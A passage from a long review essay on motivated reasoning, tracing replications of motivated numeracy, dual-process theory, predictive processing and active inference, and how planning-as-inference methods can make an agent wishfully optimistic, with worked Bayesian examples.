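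Later studies mostly confirmed that politics affects how people read such tables, but the extra bias among numerate people has been replicated less consistently. *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) lists four earlier attempts that reproduced motivated numeracy, including one by Kahan and Peters with 1,596 people and one in Australia about climate change. Connor and colleagues ran their own version with an immigration policy in place of the gun ban. They found the political bias but no sign that it was larger among numerate people. They had planned to recruit 1,600 people but ran out of money after 746, so they could have missed a modest difference.

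*A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) did not reproduce the extra bias, and its high statistical power makes sample size a less likely explanation. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, then tested five contentious issues on a large, nationally representative sample of Americans. People read a table more accurately when its result suited their politics, but numerate people were more accurate whether it suited them or not.

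Even the basic political bias doesn't always appear. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* tested 1,114 people on similar problems about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and other pandemic topics, and found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans in how often they answered correctly.

In *Lazy, not biased* (2019), Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that people with higher scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test were better at telling true news headlines from false ones, even when the headlines suited their politics. This suggests that people often believe congenial falsehoods because they haven't thought about them much.

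On balance, the evidence is against Kahan's claim that skilled reasoners are generally more biased, but it doesn't show that reflection removes the bias. Numerate people can read tables of data more accurately than other people do, whether or not they like the result, and still be more accurate when they like it.

Experimenters can test what deliberation does more directly by interfering with it than by comparing skilled and unskilled people. Molden and Higgins, in *Motivated Thinking*, describe work by Peter Ditto and colleagues in which people spent longer on unfavourable evidence than on favourable evidence, and thought of more reasons why the unfavourable evidence might be unreliable. When people had something else to think about at the same time, they judged it much less critically, so in this case the extra criticism depended on deliberation.

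### What people want and what they already believed

All these studies face the problem that people's politics reflect their beliefs as well as their desires. Suppose that Maya and Tom each think there is a 50% chance that the Cognitive Reflection Test measures open-mindedness. Maya thinks people who accept climate change are more open-minded, so if the test works, she gives them an 80% chance of scoring higher in a study. Tom thinks the opposite and gives them a 20% chance. Both agree that if the test doesn't work, either side is equally likely to come out ahead. Then they hear that people who reject climate change scored higher. By Bayes's rule,

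$$P_{\text{Maya}}(\text{works}) = \frac{0.5\times 0.2}{0.5\times 0.2+0.5\times 0.5}\approx 0.29, \qquad P_{\text{Tom}}(\text{works}) = \frac{0.5\times 0.8}{0.5\times 0.8+0.5\times 0.5}\approx 0.62$$

They now disagree about the test, although neither cares how the study came out. People who reflect more are also more likely to notice that the result bears on whether the test works. So reflective people could disagree more than others, as they did in one of Kahan's conditions, even if desire played no part. *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2* cites surveys in which the best reasoners are the most divided about climate change and gun control. That division could also arise without desire, because the best reasoners may have read more, and from different sources.

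The skin cream and gun tables are better in this respect, because there is a right answer about what the numbers show. But expectations could still influence who rechecks the numbers. Someone whose bathroom scales show 20 kilograms will step on them again, and it would be odd to call that wishful thinking. There is a hint of this effect in Kahan and colleagues' data. After controlling for politics and numeracy, they found that people were 26 percentage points more likely to read the gun table correctly when it showed that the ban increased crime. Kahan and colleagues suggest that many people across the political spectrum expected such a ban not to work.

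Stagnaro and colleagues controlled for prior beliefs, and congenial tables still had an advantage. This is better evidence of a role for desire than a simple comparison of Democrats and Republicans, but it isn't conclusive. A survey can't measure everything a person already believes about guns or immigration, and politics may be a proxy for the beliefs it misses.

A better approach is to change the motive while leaving expectations alone. Psychologists needed to do this when they studied why people credit their successes to ability and blame their failures on bad luck, because someone who expected to do well could reasonably call a failure unlucky, whatever they wanted. Molden and Higgins describe a 1982 experiment in which people took an intelligence test, pedalled hard on an exercise bike, and then heard that they had done well or badly on the test.

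| Time between exercise and result | State when they heard | Tendency to credit ability and blame luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Still worked up, and aware that it was from the exercise | Small |
| 5 minutes | Still worked up, but no longer putting it down to the exercise | Strong |
| 9 minutes | Calm again | Small |

Waiting four more minutes shouldn't change how well someone expected to do on a test. The most likely explanation is that the people in the middle group mistook their racing hearts for a reaction to the result, which made the result matter more to them. The experiment is about explanations for a test score, so we can't infer much about gun control from it, but it separates motive from expectation, which the political studies can't do.

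Kahan warns that explanations of this kind easily become circular. In a short piece that Mooney republished in *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Kahan writes that researchers need to identify both the goal and the mechanism by which it influences thought. Otherwise they claim that someone believes something because it is useful, and cite its usefulness as the evidence.

### Two planners in one head

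In *Why Motivated Reasoning?*, the researcher John Wentworth proposed a mechanism for motivated reasoning. In his example, he is playing the computer game *Civilization* at ten at night and knows it is time to get ready for bed. But he thinks that this turn isn't a natural stopping point and that losing half an hour of sleep wouldn't be so bad.

A common theory is that people evolved to reason like this because it helps them negotiate with others. Someone who has persuaded himself that he had a good reason to be two hours late will find it easier to persuade his partner. Wentworth thinks this explains only some cases, because people also reason this way when they are alone at the computer, and they often make excuses when an apology would plainly serve them better.

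Wentworth argues that motivated reasoning is a side effect of something useful and was never useful itself. On this account, people have an old planner that looks for whatever will feel good soon, and a newer one that considers the long term and what other people will think. The old planner still works by trying outputs and keeping those that lead to something pleasant. In humans, those outputs include thoughts, and the long-range planner responds to them. If someone is playing a game at night, and the thought "it's bedtime" ends the game but "it's only half an hour" doesn't, the old planner will settle on the second thought, without any intent to deceive. On Wentworth's account, the two planners haven't existed together long enough for a better way of cooperating to evolve.

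The excuse in the example that this turn is a bad place to stop may be true, in which case the old planner has only drawn attention to a convenient fact. But accepting "It's not that bad" when it is false means underestimating how tired one will be tomorrow. The same mechanism could therefore influence both which facts a person considers and how strongly they hold their beliefs.

The two planners don't correspond to Type 1 and Type 2 processing, because both planners choose, and finding a good excuse may take a lot of working memory. If Wentworth is right, people can deliberate in service of a short-term desire, which fits Ditto's finding that busy people are less critical of bad news.

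Readers raised several objections. One pointed to gamblers who think their next lottery ticket is a good bet, and competitors who overrate their chances. A gambler gets nothing immediate from overestimating the odds, unless the belief is itself a pleasure. Wentworth could say that it is, since hoping to win is enjoyable. But then a mind that simply prefers pleasant thoughts would produce the same belief, and the second planner would have no work to do. (The account does better with a gambler who wants to buy a ticket now and needs an excuse for spending the money.)

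Steven Byrnes, a researcher who has his own theory of how feelings guide thought, questioned whether motivated reasoning needs a special explanation. He pointed out that nobody asks why evolution failed to remove humans' inability to fly. Byrnes also doubted that motivated reasoning is recent, because it is hard to see how anyone could tell whether a dog or a mouse does it. This doubt is a problem for Wentworth, who accepts that finding motivated reasoning in many other mammals would be much stronger evidence that it is useful.

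Others defended motivated reasoning as useful in people. One reader finds that refusing to rationalise leads to long indecision between almost equally good options that a little unjustified confidence would resolve. Another sees motivated reasoning as a misfire of the useful habit of looking for the sense in what one is already doing.

Wentworth's evidence is mostly introspection and everyday examples, and nobody in the discussion offered an experiment that could distinguish the theories. The account is plausible for excuses, where a person wants one thing now and another later, but much less convincing for hopes about outcomes that no present choice can affect, such as the patient's hope for a good test result.

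### Whether there are two types at all

Some psychologists doubt that Type 1 and Type 2 processing are distinct. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer argue that intuitive and deliberate judgments both follow rules, and that a single theory can cover them. Evans and Stanovich reply that two different mechanisms can both follow rules. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary on their paper, objects that a model in which deliberation sometimes overrides a default answer looks much like the single-process theory they reject.

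Evans and Stanovich have some good evidence for two kinds of process. Doing a second task at the same time makes people worse at logic and more reliant on what they already believe. Intelligence predicts success on problems that require people to override an intuition, but much less so when a realistic version of the problem makes the right answer easy to see. They also cite imaging studies in which different brain areas are active when people answer by logic and by belief. A single-process theorist can explain the first two findings fairly well by saying that busy people fall back on easier rules. The imaging results are harder to explain this way, though a difference in brain activity doesn't by itself establish how many kinds of process there are.

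The independence claim doesn't depend on whether there is one process or two. If there is only one, which people carry out with more or less effort, desires could still influence it at any level of effort. If there are two, the autonomy of Type 1 processing offers some protection. A driver who is desperate to get home still sees the brake lights ahead, because she recognises them whatever her plans are, though some experiments suggest that desires can influence even perception. But emotional reactions are autonomous too, so a process can be independent of a person's plans and still be influenced by what they want.

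Decoupling matters more to the two-stage picture. To plan a picnic, a man has to imagine a sunny afternoon, but imagining it shouldn't make him more confident that it will be sunny. Type 2 processing lets him keep the imagined afternoon separate from the forecast and think of reasons why the forecast might be wrong.

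## Predictive processing and whether desires can be predictions

The man planning a picnic wants a sunny afternoon but may not expect one. But according to predictive processing, an influential theory of the brain, wanting something is a way of expecting it. If the theory is right, the distinctness claim is false, and a planner has only beliefs to work with.

*Predictive processing* is a family of theories in which the brain works by reducing *prediction error*, the mismatch between its predictions and its sensory input. Someone going downstairs in the dark predicts each step before her foot lands on it. If she miscounts and hits the floor early, the error is large and she notices at once. Prediction error here can concern any signal from the senses, whereas in model-free learning it concerned only reward. Higher levels of the brain predict the activity of lower levels, and the lower levels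 send back the errors in those predictions.

The philosopher Andy Clark lists just three basic elements: predictions, prediction errors and *precision*. Precision is the weight that the brain gives to a prediction or to a piece of evidence. Mathematically, it is one divided by the variance, so a reliable signal has high precision. Suppose a woman expects her bath to be at 38 degrees, and her foot tells her that it is at 32. If μ is the value she expects, y the value she senses, and λ_p and λ_e the precisions of her prediction and her evidence, her new estimate is

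$$\text{estimate} = \frac{\lambda_p\,\mu + \lambda_e\,y}{\lambda_p + \lambda_e}$$

If the evidence is twice as precise as the prediction, she concludes that the bath is at 34 degrees. If the prediction is five times as precise as the evidence, she concludes that it is at 37. The weight she gives the evidence is its share of the total precision, as was the helmsman's estimator gain.

She can remove the mismatch by revising her prediction and accepting that the bath is cool, or by running the hot tap until the bath is at 38 degrees. In active inference, the second also counts as inference.

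### Predictions too firm to revise

On the radical version of the theory, precision determines which of the two happens. If the woman's prediction of a hot bath is precise enough, nothing her foot tells her will shift it, and the only way left to remove the error is to turn on the tap. To want a hot bath is then to predict one too firmly to revise. Clark defends this view in *Beyond desire?* (2019), arguing that desires are webs of prior beliefs and that a single kind of state does the work of both belief and desire. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, see "no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions". (Karl Friston is the neuroscientist behind much of the mathematics.)

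According to predictive processing, the brain starts a simple movement, such as picking up a glass, by predicting the sensations the arm would produce if the hand were already around the glass. The arm's actual sensations are different, which produces an error. The brain holds the prediction fixed, and reflexes in the spinal cord contract the muscles until the sensations match it, so the prediction works as the command to move. The account explains longer projects in a similar way. In *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, Yon, Heyes and Press give the example of a hungry rat that presses a lever because it expects not to be hungry later, and therefore expects itself to press.

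This view keeps direction of fit, but Van de Cruys and his coauthors describe the direction as a constant negotiation that depends on how confident the agent is that it can reach the state it predicts. A child who thinks of herself as brilliant at maths may work hard to live up to the idea. If her marks stay poor, her confidence falls, and she revises her opinion of herself instead. On their account, a single state began as a goal and became a belief. A two-stage theorist would say the child has both an opinion about her ability and a wish to be good at maths, and that the wish may well survive the bad marks.

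A theory with only one kind of state is simpler, but we can't infer from this that the brain uses only one kind, because a brain that worked that way could be inefficient. The philosopher Colin Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, imagines someone who opens the front door and sees an elephant. If the error signal carries very little information, the brain has to guess again and again, like a parent who offers a fussy toddler one food after another and hears only "no". If the signal carries enough information to identify the elephant at once, the brain could have sent that description upwards without any prediction. Guessing also takes time that an animal facing a lion doesn't have. Klein accepts that prediction is sometimes worthwhile, for example in controlling movement.

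### The dark room

If the brain's only aim is to reduce prediction error, it is hard to see why anyone would leave a dark, silent room where nothing happens. Sun and Firestone argue in *The Dark Room Problem* that this puzzle is more serious than it looks. Klein (2018) traces it in *What do predictive coders want?* to David Mumford, who in 1992 compared a cortex that predicts the world perfectly to a person in nirvana, though he meant this as an observation rather than an objection.

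Predictive processing doesn't obviously explain why hunger would make a person leave the dark room. As Klein points out, it is easy to predict that someone who stays there will get steadily hungrier and then die. The theory still has to explain why the person should care about that outcome.

One reply appeals to curiosity. In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argue that an agent that minimises its errors over the long term will explore, because what it learns will improve its later predictions. This gives the agent a reason to leave the dark room, but it doesn't explain much of what people do outside it. In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone mention people who replay a favourite song, though they have little left to learn from it, and a terminally ill patient who takes a long-postponed trip with little time left to use any better predictions.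 They also object that "long term" could mean a day, a lifetime or the history of the species.

Friston replies that people have predictions about themselves as well as about the world. They don't expect to spend their lives in dark rooms, so finding themselves in one produces an error, which they remove by leaving. Sun and Firestone agree that this prediction would make a person leave, but they worry that the same kind of explanation could be given for any behaviour. People would dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds. Sun and Firestone compare this to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. Noam Chomsky objected that if everything a person likes doing counts as reinforcing, the word no longer explains why they do it.

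Van de Cruys and colleagues answer that the predictions aren't arbitrary, because an animal's body gives it certain expectations from the start, such as an adequate level of glucose in the blood. The animal keeps these expectations even in a famine, so it keeps looking for food. Once a theorist has specified the animal's body and surroundings, the animal's behaviour should follow from its attempt to reduce prediction error over the long term. They add that ordinary explanations can be just as circular, such as "people give to charity because they want to be charitable".

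That is a fair criticism of lazy explanations, but desires can be attributed on independent evidence. In the devaluation experiments, Adams and Dickinson had reason to think the rats' desire was weaker because they had made the rats ill, and this reason didn't depend on the lever presses they were trying to explain. Predictive processing needs an equally independent way to find out how precise a prediction is. Van de Cruys and colleagues have one suggestive case, in which changing how confident people are that a placebo will relieve their pain also changes how much relief they get. This shows that a confident prediction can affect pain, but not that it can make somebody want something.

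Sun and Firestone respond to the appeal to bodily needs by adding to the room a drip that supplies the right nutrients and a thermostat that keeps the temperature comfortable. They suggest that most people would still want to leave. Theorists could attribute further favourable predictions to these people, about seeing their friends or going for a hike. But which predictions count as favourable depends on the person. An ascetic might look forward to a day of solitary meditation and dread a feast. If theorists can identify a person's optimistic predictions only by asking what the person wants, they haven't replaced desires with predictions.

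Optimistic predictions at least lead people to do what they want. Sun and Firestone also describe a man who predicts, knowing himself, that he will drink too much on a night out, so he takes less cash and asks his friends to keep an eye on him. If predictions drive action, his prediction should make him drink more, and his friends, who now expect it too, should encourage him.

A defender of the view that desires are predictions can explain why people who predict a stock-market crash don't try to cause one. According to Van de Cruys and colleagues, only precise predictions about the body's own movements engage the muscles directly. The drinker is harder to explain, because he is predicting his own behaviour. The defender could say that his prediction isn't precise enough to move him, but he may be very confident of it, and confidence is supposed to turn a prediction into a desire. The natural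 description is that he expects to do something he doesn't want to do.

Sims's *The Problems with Prediction* treats the dark room problem as several related concerns, and the replies to the problem support this view. It is fairly easy to explain why an animal leaves the room, but much harder to explain why it leaves for one thing rather than another without mentioning what it wants.

### Learning that the water is contaminated

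Suppose a woman's desire to drink consists in the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water", which she holds too firmly to revise. Then she learns that the water is contaminated. In *A Humean challenge to predictive coding*, Klein (2021) argues that the theory has inconsistent requirements in cases like this. The prediction must be fixed, because otherwise she could deal with thirst by ceasing to predict that she will drink, but it must also be revisable, because otherwise she will drink the contaminated water.

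Junker and colleagues explain that ordinary Bayesian updating won't produce the right mixture. If the prediction of drinking responded to evidence in the usual way, a long spell without water would count against it. A woman lost in the desert would gradually stop expecting to drink and so, on this theory, stop wanting to.

Defenders of the theory could add an exception to the prediction, such as "when I am thirsty, I drink water, unless it is contaminated". But a thirsty person might also refuse water because she is fasting for religious reasons or on hunger strike, and nobody is born with predictions about those. Sun and Firestone add that a prediction with enough exceptions describes her behavior without explaining it.

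Van de Cruys and colleagues would handle these cases by changing the precision of predictions instead of their content. A hunger striker still predicts that she will be fed, but her political expectations have temporarily become more precise than her bodily ones. Expectations can gain precision when people repeat an action until it becomes a habit, when they adopt the goals of their parents and friends, or when things go better than they expected. *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld, 2024) gives a similar answer, in which some predictions take priority over others.

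This allows a person's priorities to change, but it leaves unclear why they should change at the right moment. A sign that reads "unsafe to drink" is evidence about the water, not about how reliably the woman's past predictions of drinking have come true, so it is hard to see why it should lower the precision of those predictions. If she lowers it because she doesn't want to be ill, the explanation again depends on a desire, which the theory was supposed to remove. Junker and colleagues similarly argue that the theory risks explaining an agent by putting a second agent inside it to adjust the settings.

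They also raise the case of Buridan's ass. If the animal predicts eating from each bale of hay with equal precision, nothing in the theory favours one over the other. They reject the suggestion that random noise in the brain could break the tie, arguing that the options would then no longer be equal. This seems too quick, because noise could determine which bale the animal walks to without making that bale more attractive, and Pollock recommended picking at random in such cases.

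The contaminated water is a slightly awkward example, because the woman's ultimate goal needn't change. She still wants to stay healthy, and has learned that drinking this water won't help. A theory in which she compares the consequences of different actions could explain why she doesn't drink it. The rats in the devaluation experiments are a better example of learning a new value, because they stopped wanting a food while still knowing that the lever brought it. A single prediction that pressing will be followed by eating pellets can't represent both the desire and the knowledge, since one changed and the other didn't.

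### Where the hand is and where it should be

Yon, Heyes and Press have a more direct argument against using one state for both jobs. A man's hand is in his lap, and he wants to pick up a mug 40 centimetres away. On the radical view, he moves because his brain predicts that his hand is already at the mug, but he also needs to know where his hand actually is.

The formula for combining a prediction with evidence shows why this is a problem. If the prediction is nine times as precise as the signals from his arm, his brain estimates that his hand is 36 centimetres from his lap, almost at the mug, before he has moved. If the signals are nine times as precise as the prediction, the estimate is 4 centimetres, which is much more accurate, but the brain has then largely discarded the prediction that was supposed to move the arm. Yon and colleagues call precision zero-sum, since giving more weight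 to a prediction means giving less to the evidence that could correct it. According to Klein, if people perceive their brain's best current hypothesis, as most versions of the theory hold, then they would act by hallucinating that they had already succeeded.

The usual reply is that the brain turns down the signals from a moving limb until the movement is complete. Clark denies that this is an ad hoc addition, because researchers have found that this damping goes wrong in movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease. But Yon and colleagues point out that people can watch their own movements as they make them. If something unexpectedly disturbs their reach, they correct it on the way, which would be difficult if their brain were ignoring where their hand was.

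A defender can also say that different levels of the brain hold different predictions. One level might predict the sensations of a hand on the mug while another tracks the hand by sight. Yon and colleagues accept that some levels may not distinguish between what is true and what the agent is aiming at, but they deny that every level could lack the distinction. If the defender needs one state that changes with the evidence and another that persists despite it, the two states have different functions, even if both are called predictions.

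Baltieri and Buckley's block-pushing agent showed that an agent can use false predictions to act. But according to the argument from the hand, people often have to aim at one state while accurately perceiving another, which this agent couldn't do. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder can even feel a strong urge to do something, such as checking a lock again, while believing that it will achieve nothing.

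### Scoring plans

Junker and colleagues argue that these objections apply to only one of two theories called predictive processing. In the *optimistic* version, the agent has fixed expectations of favourable outcomes and acts to make them come true. This works only if the agent is wrong about the world, since an animal in a barren place must keep expecting to find food there. In the *preference* version, which goes back to a 2015 paper by Friston and others, the agent predicts the results of several plans and compares them with the outcomes it prefers.

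It makes the comparison with a score called *expected free energy*. Free energy is a measure of prediction error that a brain could feasibly calculate, and expected free energy is a related quantity for observations that the agent hasn't made yet. For a plan π, one way to write the score is

$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{\sum_{o} Q(o\mid\pi)\,\ln\frac{Q(o\mid\pi)}{P^*(o)}}_{\text{risk}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{s} Q(s\mid\pi)\,H\bigl[P(o\mid s)\bigr]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

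Q(o | π) is the probability the agent assigns to outcome o if it follows the plan, and P*(o) is that outcome's probability in its preferred distribution. The risk is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* of the predicted outcomes from the preferred ones. It is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows as the agent expects more of the outcomes that are rare in its preferred distribution. H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so the ambiguity is how uncertain the agent would still be about its observations if it knew which hidden state s it was in.

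Take an agent in the dark room that prefers to be fed with probability 0.9 and hungry with probability 0.1. If it stays, it predicts the reverse, 0.1 and 0.9. If it goes out, it predicts 0.7 and 0.3. The risks are

$$\text{stay: } 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.9} + 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} \approx 1.76, \qquad \text{go out: } 0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.9} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.1} \approx 0.15$$

Lower scores make a plan more likely. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) sets out the usual version, in which a plan's prior probability is proportional to e^(−G), where G is the plan's score. The prior is the probability before any evidence about which plan the agent is following. If the agent can always tell whether it is hungry, neither plan has any ambiguity, and the agent goes out with a probability of about 0.83.

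Ambiguity matters when one plan would give the agent more information than another. Suppose two paths lead to the same food. On each path, the agent will be at one of two equally likely places, and it has no preference about what the signposts read. On the clear path, the signpost shows which place it has reached. On the foggy path, it can only guess at the letters, so either reading is equally likely wherever it is. The foggy path therefore has an extra ambiguity of ln 2, or about 0.69, which makes the agent half as likely to choose it as the clear path. The bather who turned the tap to find out which way was hot also acted to get information, but she needed it only to help her control the temperature. Here, the information improves the plan's score even if the agent has no further use for it.

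This version answers the earlier objections fairly easily. The agent in the dark room can predict its own hunger perfectly and still leave, because the predicted hunger doesn't match its preferences. The woman with the contaminated water can change her prediction of what drinking will do and still prefer to be healthy. The man reaching for the mug can represent his hand as in his lap while he plans to move it. Junker and colleagues give the example of someone on a diet. The optimistic version requires her to predict stubbornly that she won't eat the cake, whereas the preference version lets her predict correctly that the cake would satisfy one of her preferences and still choose a plan in which she doesn't eat it.

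### What the matrices keep apart

In computer models of this kind, the agent stores what it knows and what it prefers in separate tables of probabilities, or matrices.

| Matrix | What it holds | In the dark room |
|---|---|---|
| A | The chance of each observation in each hidden state | An empty stomach feels like hunger |
| B | The chance of moving from one state to another under each plan | Going out usually leads to food |
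| C | The outcomes the agent prefers | Fed 0.9, hungry 0.1 |

(The letters vary. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, use a capital C for beliefs about which path the agent will take, and a small c for its preferences.)

Junker and colleagues illustrate the separation with an agent that prefers to see red. It begins without knowing which parts of its world are red and which are blue. As it explores, it sees only blue, so it changes its A matrix and comes to expect blue everywhere. Its C matrix doesn't change, and it still prefers red.

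For example, the agent might learn by counting. If it starts with an imaginary count of one for each colour and then sees blue 98 times at some location, it gives blue a probability of 99/100 there. Its preference for red can stay at 0.9. An agent with only one number for red would have to either learn that its world is blue and stop wanting red, or keep wanting red and be wrong about its world.

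In their terms, the A and B matrices function as beliefs because the agent corrects them to fit its observations. The C matrix functions as desires because the agent uses it to choose between plans and doesn't correct it when the world fails to match it. This fits the Humean theory of motivation and looks a lot like the two-stage picture.

Preferences can still affect what such an agent comes to believe, by affecting where it goes and therefore what it observes. Torresan and colleagues compared four simulated agents navigating to a goal in a simple grid. The agents differed in how strongly they preferred the goal and in whether they also preferred a series of intermediate steps towards it. Agents with intermediate goals performed best but learned less about what their actions did in the rest of the grid.

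### Whether the preferences are still beliefs

Many of the people who build these models deny that they have brought desires back. In a 2022 textbook, Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston wrote that a preference for a course of action becomes simply a belief about what the agent expects to do and encounter. They acknowledged that this would seem strange to anyone used to separating value from belief. Friston and colleagues still describe preferred outcomes as prior beliefs. But in *Active Inference*, a paper on how to define agency in AI systems, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, including Friston (2026), maintain that active inference "explicitly preserves" the classical structure of belief and desire. On their account, an agent can believe it is in one state and desire an outcome that hasn't happened yet.

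Part of the disagreement is about the word "belief", which in this literature means any probability distribution. Junker and colleagues point out that a distribution's direction of fit depends on how the agent uses it, not on the distribution itself. A modeller can turn any finite list of utilities into a probability distribution by raising e to the power of each utility and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Writing a thirsty person's desire for water in this form doesn't turn it into an opinion about water.

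One feature of the score does support Parr and his coauthors. For the agent in the dark room, a guaranteed meal has a risk of ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11, while a plan with a 90% chance of a meal has a risk of zero because it matches the preferred distribution exactly. The agent therefore scores the gamble better than the guaranteed meal, partly because it will learn something from the outcome. Somebody who simply wants food would take the guaranteed meal. In this respect the agent treats its preferred distribution as a forecast to fulfil, although a modeller can make the effect as small as they like by setting the preferred probability of being fed closer to 1.

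But the agent already has another forecast. It thinks it will go out with a probability of 0.83, find food 70% of the time if it does, and be fed 10% of the time if it stays. Its credence in being fed is 0.83 × 0.7 + 0.17 × 0.1, or about 0.60. The agent would be contradicting itself if the 0.9 in its C matrix were also a belief about whether it will be fed, but not if the 0.9 is a preference, since anyone can want something to be more likely than it is. Parr and his coauthors could call 0.9 the prior and 0.60 the considered opinion, but an agent ordinarily reaches its new opinion by updating its prior on evidence. This agent got the 0.60 from its A and B matrices and used the 0.9 only to decide how likely it was to go out.

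The distinction would be less secure if the agent learned its preferences in the same way as its beliefs. In 2021, Noor Sajid and colleagues proposed a model of this kind, in which an agent comes to prefer whatever it observes most often. In their simulations, an agent that met obstacles more often than its goal learned to seek out the obstacles. Junker and colleagues give the example of an agent in an Italian village with one restaurant. It orders at random, happens to have spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, concludes that it likes spaghetti, and always orders it from then on.

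In a model like that, a separate C matrix makes little difference, because the same experience pushes expectations and preferences towards the same values. Real preferences don't work this way, since one mouthful can put someone off a dish, and people can eat the same canteen lunch for years without coming to like it. Junker and colleagues conclude that predictive processing probably can't explain how people learn what they like while keeping a single kind of state with a single rule for updating it.

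Friston's *free energy principle* holds that anything that maintains itself over time will at least appear to minimise free energy. Some of its supporters infer that there are no desires or goals, only systems that seem to predict their surroundings. But if the principle only allows us to redescribe a person as minimising free energy, it applies equally to a drop of oil, and we can't use it to tell whether the person has separate beliefs and desires or a single kind of state.

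The preference version of predictive processing is therefore compatible with the distinctness claim but provides little evidence for it. Its agents can believe one thing and prefer another because the modellers gave them a separate C matrix for preferences. The devaluation experiments provide better evidence that animals also have separate beliefs and preferences.

The independence claim is less safe. Suppose a second agent in the dark room has the same A and B matrices but is trying to fast, so it prefers to be hungry with probability 0.9. It goes out with probability 0.26, and its credence that it will be fed is also about 0.26, while the first agent's is 0.60. The two agents have the same evidence about food and the same beliefs about what each plan would lead to. Their credences differ only because they want different things and so expect to act differently. Each agent's desire really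 does change how likely it is to be fed, so this isn't wishful thinking. However, some other ways of planning by inference can make an agent too optimistic about things it can't affect.

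## Planning by inference and the wishful thinking it can produce

A planner can also work backwards, assuming success and inferring which actions it must have taken. Researchers call this *planning as inference*. It makes choices using Bayes's rule, which people normally use to form beliefs.

The standard version, which Levine (2018) sets out in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, adds an imaginary observation to the agent's world model. Call it W, for "it went well". If r is the reward from taking action a and getting outcome o, on a scale where the best possible reward is 0, then the probability of W is e^r. A perfect outcome always produces W, and worse outcomes are exponentially less likely to. The agent then updates as though it had observed W:

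$$P(a,o\mid W)\;\propto\;P(a)\,P(o\mid a)\,e^{\,r(a,o)}$$

P(a) is the probability of each action before any planning, and is usually the same for all of them. If each action has only one possible outcome, planning makes the action with the highest reward the most probable. Levine admits that the exponential may look like a "peculiar and arbitrary choice". *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) makes this a serious criticism, and attributes the exponential's popularity to mathematical convenience.

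### Whether to pay for parking

Suppose a driver can pay 1 to park, or park without paying and lose 4 if a warden comes. A warden is as likely to come as not, so not paying costs 2 on average, and she should pay.

| Action and outcome | Chance of the outcome, given the action | Reward | e^reward | Chance × e^reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays | 1 | −1 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| Doesn't pay, no warden | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
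| Doesn't pay, warden | 0.5 | −4 | 0.018 | 0.009 |

Paying scores 0.368 and not paying scores 0.509, so inference gives not paying a probability of about 58%. It also makes her about 98% confident that no warden will come if she doesn't pay (0.5/0.509), although the real chance is 50%.

These are the exponential weights that made the walker with the umbrella wishful, with δ equal to 1, but here they come from a planning method.

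The arithmetic would be right if W had been observed. Someone who heard the next day that the driver hadn't paid and that things had gone well for her should conclude that the warden probably stayed away. The driver's mistake is to treat W as observed when she only hopes for it.

Levine explains the error as an assumption that the agent can influence the world at a price. The logarithm of an action's score can be rewritten as

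$$\ln\sum_o P(o\mid a)\,e^{\,r(a,o)}=\max_{Q}\left[\sum_o Q(o)\,r(a,o)-\sum_o Q(o)\ln\frac{Q(o)}{P(o\mid a)}\right]$$

Q is any set of probabilities the agent might pretend to face, and the last term is the KL divergence of Q from the real probabilities. If the driver pretends that the chance of no warden is 98%, her expected loss drops from 2 to 0.072, but the divergence adds 0.603. The total of 0.675 is less than the 1 she would pay for parking. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the same diagnosis. Higher stakes make the problem worse. If all the losses double, the probability of not paying rises to 79%.

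### Holding the world fixed

Levine's repair is to let the agent update only its beliefs about its own actions, and to hold its beliefs about the world fixed. Each action then gets the exponential of its average reward, instead of the average of the exponentials. Paying scores e⁻¹, or 0.368, and not paying scores e⁻², or 0.135, so the driver pays with a probability of about 73%. She still thinks a warden is as likely as not. (She doesn't always pay because the method gives some credit for keeping the choice random. If the losses double, she pays 88% of the time.)

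*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) reaches the same 73% with a different method. It treats the agent's whole policy, its rule for what to do in each situation, as the unknown to be inferred, and weights each policy by the exponential of its expected reward. Outcomes and changes in the world are not part of the inference.

The chance of each outcome *given* each action has to stay fixed. The overall chance of an outcome may change with the agent's choice, as it did for the agents in the dark room. But if the warden's round doesn't depend on who has paid, nothing the driver does can keep him away. Without the repair, her credence that he will stay away still rises from 50% to 78% before she has decided anything.

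The mathematics must therefore distinguish what the agent controls from what it doesn't. Probability theory doesn't supply this distinction, since a joint distribution over actions and outcomes treats them alike. In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) call the error of ignoring this distinction "optimistic inference", and describe the correction as recognising that an agent can't manipulate the noise in its environment.

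Planning by inference can easily blur the boundary between modelling the world and planning. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) finds that when a looser approximation lets beliefs about how the world changes vary, those beliefs shift towards high-value states. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang and Schuurmans, 2022) addresses the same problem in programs that learn by imitating past runs with high scores. In very random environments, a high score may be due to luck. The paper's method separates what the program controls from what it doesn't, and it did significantly better in such environments.

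### Which kind of inference planning is

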